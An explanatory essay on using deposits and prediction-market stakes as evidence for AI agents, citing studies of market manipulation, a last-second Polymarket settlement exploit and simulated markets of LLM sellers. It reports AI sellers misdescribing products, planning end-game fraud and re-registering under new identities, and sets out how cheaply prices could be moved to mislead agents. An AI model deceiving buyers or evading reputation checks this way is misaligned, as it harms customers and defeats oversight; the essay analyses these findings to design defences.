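G has to include everything the sender gains. If one $500 deposit backs 100 false listings that earn $20 each, the liar makes $2,000 and will go ahead even if they are certain to lose the deposit.

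Requiring a deposit for each account makes it expensive to run many fake ones. Fifty accounts at $500 each tie up $25,000, and if the site exposes the whole group half the time, the attacker loses $12,500 on average. But the site has to hold all the deposits at the same time, or an attacker can withdraw the money from one account and use it to open the next, much as a Sybil attacker can reuse the same computers when identity tests happen at different times.

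The risk that somebody fills a spoof order works like a small deposit. Suppose a spoofer would lose $20 if it had to buy the shares it pretends to want. If there is a 1% chance that somebody fills the order before the spoofer cancels it, the average loss is 20 cents. At the best bid, where the chance might be 20%, the average loss is $4.

### What it costs to move a prediction market

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. Anyone who wants to move the price has to put money at risk by trading, so prices should be harder to fake than votes.

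The money a manipulator spends is much more than it stands to lose. Many markets on the site Manifold use a formula instead of an order book. The site holds a stock of "yes" shares and "no" shares, and sets the price of "yes" at:

price of yes = no shares ÷ (no shares + yes shares)

When a trader pays in x, the site adds x shares to each of its stocks of "yes" and "no" shares, then gives the trader "yes" shares until the product of the two stocks is the same as before. If the site starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. A manipulator who pushes it to 55% pays about 106 and gets 201 "yes" shares. If the event has an even chance, those shares are worth about 100.5 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose only about 5.

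Early experiments suggested that manipulation wouldn't last. In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran laboratory markets in which some traders had an extra incentive to distort the price. The other traders anticipated the biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate, according to the summary in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). In theory, manipulators can even make prices more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009) showed in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* that uncertainty about what price a manipulator wants can make informed trading more profitable, which gives others a reason to become informed.

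A 1998 racetrack experiment by Camerer also found little lasting effect, but it used bets that could be retracted. Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test with bets they left in place. For each of 817 markets on Manifold, they randomly chose whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone. Each push cost at most 200 units of the site's currency, which users could turn into a $2 donation to charity. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down started at 10 points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

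An agent that waited a week before trusting a new price would therefore have avoided only a quarter of the distortion. Averaging the price over that week would have helped even less, because the gap was larger earlier. The distortion was modest, since a push from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by only 1.22. It would matter mainly to an agent whose decision was already close.

Some markets corrected themselves faster than others. The table shows how much of the push disappeared within a week.

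| Characteristic of the market | Markets with it | Markets without it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| The same question was on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. All three fit Rasooly and Rozzi's model. In a busier market, traders react to the push sooner, and a larger number of traders have more money with which to undo it. The outside forecast matters because traders partly learn from the price they are supposed to correct. In the model, a trader's belief after seeing the price is:

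new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × own estimate

If λ is 1, everyone adopts the manipulated price and nobody pushes it back. An outside forecast gives traders something else to rely on. By the same reasoning, AI agents that treat market prices as their main evidence and also trade on them would make manipulation last longer.

The result doesn't seem to depend on play money. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank faster than in the main experiment, perhaps only because these markets were busier, but it remained after six days.

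### Larger markets and the news

Larger markets cost more to move. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) analysed 173.7 million Polymarket trades. Where they could measure the effect of trading on the price, a median of $21,773 in one-sided trading accompanied a five-point move. The median varied by category, from $6,800 for culture markets to about $110,000 for sports markets.

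Traders get most of this money back on average. A trader who pushes a price from 50% to 55% overpays by about 2.5 points on average, so holding the contracts until the event is decided costs about 5% of the outlay, or roughly $1,000 at the median.

Ibrahim and Zaki also found that news articles cited a market's odds about a third more often than usual after a sudden move of at least five points. This doesn't show that anyone manipulated the price, because real news can move both the market and the press. Only about 1.4% of the moves led to a citation within a week. Dividing the cost of a move by the chance of a citation gives an expected cost of $0.7 million to $1 million per cited move. The figure is similar for obscure and prominent markets, because journalists rarely quote the ones that are cheap to move.

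An AI agent that searches prediction markets directly would remove this protection. A manipulator could target an obscure market that answers the agent's question. In the least prominent fifth of markets, the median five-point move took only $5,171.

None of these studies measured how far a manipulated price misleads an AI agent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) comes closest. Its traders are small language models that see the current prices, and one adversary has instructions to work out the true answer and bet against it. The adversary's best strategy was to stop betting once the true answer's price passed 65%, which suggests that manipulation works best while a market is still undecided.

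Distrusting prices can also do harm. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) asked people acting as managers to make decisions using market prices. When manipulators were present, the managers underused the information that prices still contained. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### Changing the result of the bet

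A stake is evidence only if the sender can't influence who wins. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. Dai and colleagues found that a trader could buy the contract and then trade enough bitcoin in the last ten seconds to change the outcome.

Dai and colleagues flagged the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second trading on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. A side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary periods, but 34% of the time in flagged periods when the last-second trading went against it. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the flagged periods and broke even in the rest, while ordinary retail traders lost $7.6 million in those same flagged periods. The researchers picked out these accounts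 by their profits, so some may have profited from luck rather than manipulation.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and soon it was averaging over the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then had about a sixth of its former effect. Over the 79 days before the change, Dai and colleagues' method picked out 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in flagged periods. Over the next 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000. Last-second pushes against the favourite had also been winning more often than normal, and after the change they no longer did. Traders selected for high profits usually earn less afterwards, which may account for some of the fall in profits but can't explain the change in how often these pushes won.

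### AI sellers with and without deposits

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests deposits on AI sellers in a simulated market. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. A seller earns $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by selling a poor one as good.

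In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also attach an $8 deposit to a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

Lying adds $2 to the profit on each product, so by the formula it is less profitable than honesty once the chance of a challenge exceeds 2/8, or 25%. The paper gives this threshold, but it ignores that a seller can make more poor products than good ones. Each seller could spend $18 a round on production, enough for nine poor products or four good ones. If deposits don't come out of that budget, nine lies earn $54 minus $72 times the chance of a challenge, compared with $16 for four honest sales, so the chance of a challenge has to exceed about 53%. The deposit still deters lying if buyers respond to their incentives, because a successful challenge earns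 them $7.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of misdescribed products fell from about 13% to 3%. Both sides earned more because sellers made more good products, which create more value.

The comparison is unfair to ratings, however. The buyers had more than enough money to buy every product, and every product sold, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. The deposits were also voluntary. A calculating seller would have lied only about products without a deposit, and the buyers would have bought those too. Voluntary deposits protect an agent only if it is willing to reject claims that lack them.

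Deposits also reduced deception less under some kinds of pressure. In further runs, deposits cut the number of misdescribed products sold from 7.4 to 0 when sellers received a message about rising fees and from 9.6 to 1.0 when the message was about an urgent debt, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 when it was about a price war. Oddly, all the markets under pressure had less deception than the market with ratings and no pressure. These differences are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about whether sellers in that market could talk to each other, and there were only five runs of each version.

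The finding that every seller planned to cheat at the end comes from interviews. The researchers asked each seller whether it would switch to low quality if the current round were the last and its reputation would then be deleted, and all said yes. When asked to imagine that past fraud had earned them many bad reviews, 63% said they would start again under a new identity. Their actual conduct was less uniform but also included cheating. In the market with only ratings, sellers restarted with a clean record 10.6 times per run, and about 26% of the products they listed were poor ones described as good.

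A seller can abandon a reputation by opening a new account, and the reputation loses its value as a stake when the seller plans to leave. A deposit avoids both problems because a seller who misleads the buyer loses it on that same sale.

### Penalties that lower a seller's reputation

Most sites still rely on reputation, and they often can't check whether a seller's claims are true. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty that uses only customer complaints. Each round, a seller's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1, recovers slightly and then falls by:

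penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ)

The penalty is zero if the complaint rate is below τ, a tolerance for satisfied customers who complain by mistake. In the main setting, τ is 7.5% and about 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake. The site chooses c, which sets the overall severity of the penalty. When λ is 3.6, the penalty for a top-rated seller is 4.6 times the penalty for a seller with no reputation and the same complaint rate. The researchers assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint about a trusted seller is likely to reflect more lies.

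The rule was tested in simulated markets built from real product catalogues, with 30 competing sellers. The sellers ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and wrote their own listings. Telling them to be honest had not worked, as 63% to 80% of the features they added under competition were false.

Honest sellers lost no sales under the new rule. They lost about 4% under three established ways of scoring reputation, 9% under a flat penalty, and 11% under the new rule without its tolerance. Lying sellers lost customers as their ratings fell, which protected buyers even if the lies continued.

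The penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers lied. They became more honest only when, after their reputation fell, the software also gave them a short note telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have caused the drop. When the note stayed in place from then on, false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general note given at the same moments, with no mention of reputation, had no effect.

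Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. But in their own results, a version of the note that appeared every round made sellers more honest even when lying carried no penalty, so the note's wording may explain part of the change. A dishonest seller would also leave the note out of its agent's instructions.

The rule fails if misled customers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones. Competitors may also be able to damage a seller's valuable reputation with fake complaints, which take little effort to make, but the study didn't test this. An honest seller with 1,000 customers would get about 50 mistaken complaints and could absorb only 25 fake ones before its reputation began to fall. The penalty is largest for the most trusted sellers.

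### Mistaken, poor and wealthy senders

A stake shows that a sender is willing to risk money, but the claim may still be false, because people who are sincerely wrong will also post a deposit. Suppose that for every 100 true claims of some kind, 80 honest people speak up. For every 100 false ones, 10 honest people make the claim by mistake, and 30 liars make it too. The table shows how different deposits change the likelihood ratio.

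| Deposit | Claims made if true | Claims made if false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| Deters all liars and no honest senders | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Deters all liars and half the honest senders | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Deters no liars and half the honest senders | 40 | 35 | 1.14 |

Even a deposit that deters every liar doesn't deter senders who are honestly mistaken, so it raises the ratio only to 8. An agent still has to consider how the sender came to believe the claim.

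If half the honest senders can't afford the deposit, the claims that remain are just as reliable, but the agent hears only half as many true ones. It also learns less from silence. When all honest senders can pay, silence has a ratio of 20/90, or 0.22, which is strong evidence that the claim is false. When half can't, the ratio is 60/95, or 0.63. An agent that ignored this difference would be too quick to reject true claims that poor senders couldn't afford to make. A site could reduce the problem by letting other people put up the deposit, or by accepting a long record of accurate claims instead.

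The last row of the table is the worst case. As with a flat fee for reviews, liars with a lot to gain pay more readily than ordinary customers, so the signal becomes weaker than a free one. Larger deposits would deter the liars but silence more customers. Hanson and Oprea argue that a large false bet also attracts people who can profit by betting against it, which is one reply to the objection that wealth buys influence. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment suggests that this correction happens, but slowly and incompletely, at least in small markets.

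### Who decides what was false

Somebody has to decide whether a claim was false, and they will sometimes get it wrong. Suppose an honest sender gains B from making a true claim and loses the deposit by mistake with probability e. Honest people take part only if B exceeds e × D, and liars stay away only if q × D exceeds G. A deposit that satisfies both conditions exists only if:

q ÷ e > G ÷ B

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict. If the judge catches half of all lies and wrongly punishes 2% of honest claims, the ratio is 25. Some deposit will then work as long as a liar gains less than 25 times as much as an honest sender. If the judge wrongly punishes 20% of honest claims, the limit falls to 2.5, and changing the deposit cannot raise it.

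Deposits are most useful for claims that somebody can check easily and soon, such as whether a product is waterproof. They are less useful for a forecast about the next decade, or for a question that can only be settled by a vote that fake accounts can flood.

### Weighing a stake

An agent should compare the stake with what the sender gains and with the chance of getting caught. A $50 deposit on a $20 kettle can be stronger evidence than a $10,000 bet by a company whose share price depends on the answer. If the agent can't estimate the sender's gain even roughly, it shouldn't give the claim much extra weight because of the stake.

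An agent weighing a claim backed by a stake has to check that the sender can't withdraw the stake before the claim is settled, that the same money isn't also backing other claims, and that the sender has no control over the verdict. For a market price, the agent can check whether anyone has traded recently, how many traders there are, and whether an independent forecast agrees.

The sender also has to care about losing the stake. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) proposes measuring a language model's confidence by the size of its bets, which software can read more easily than phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". Bet size may work as a measure when the model is trying to be accurate. But a model betting play money has no real stake, so one instructed to mislead can bet as much as it likes.
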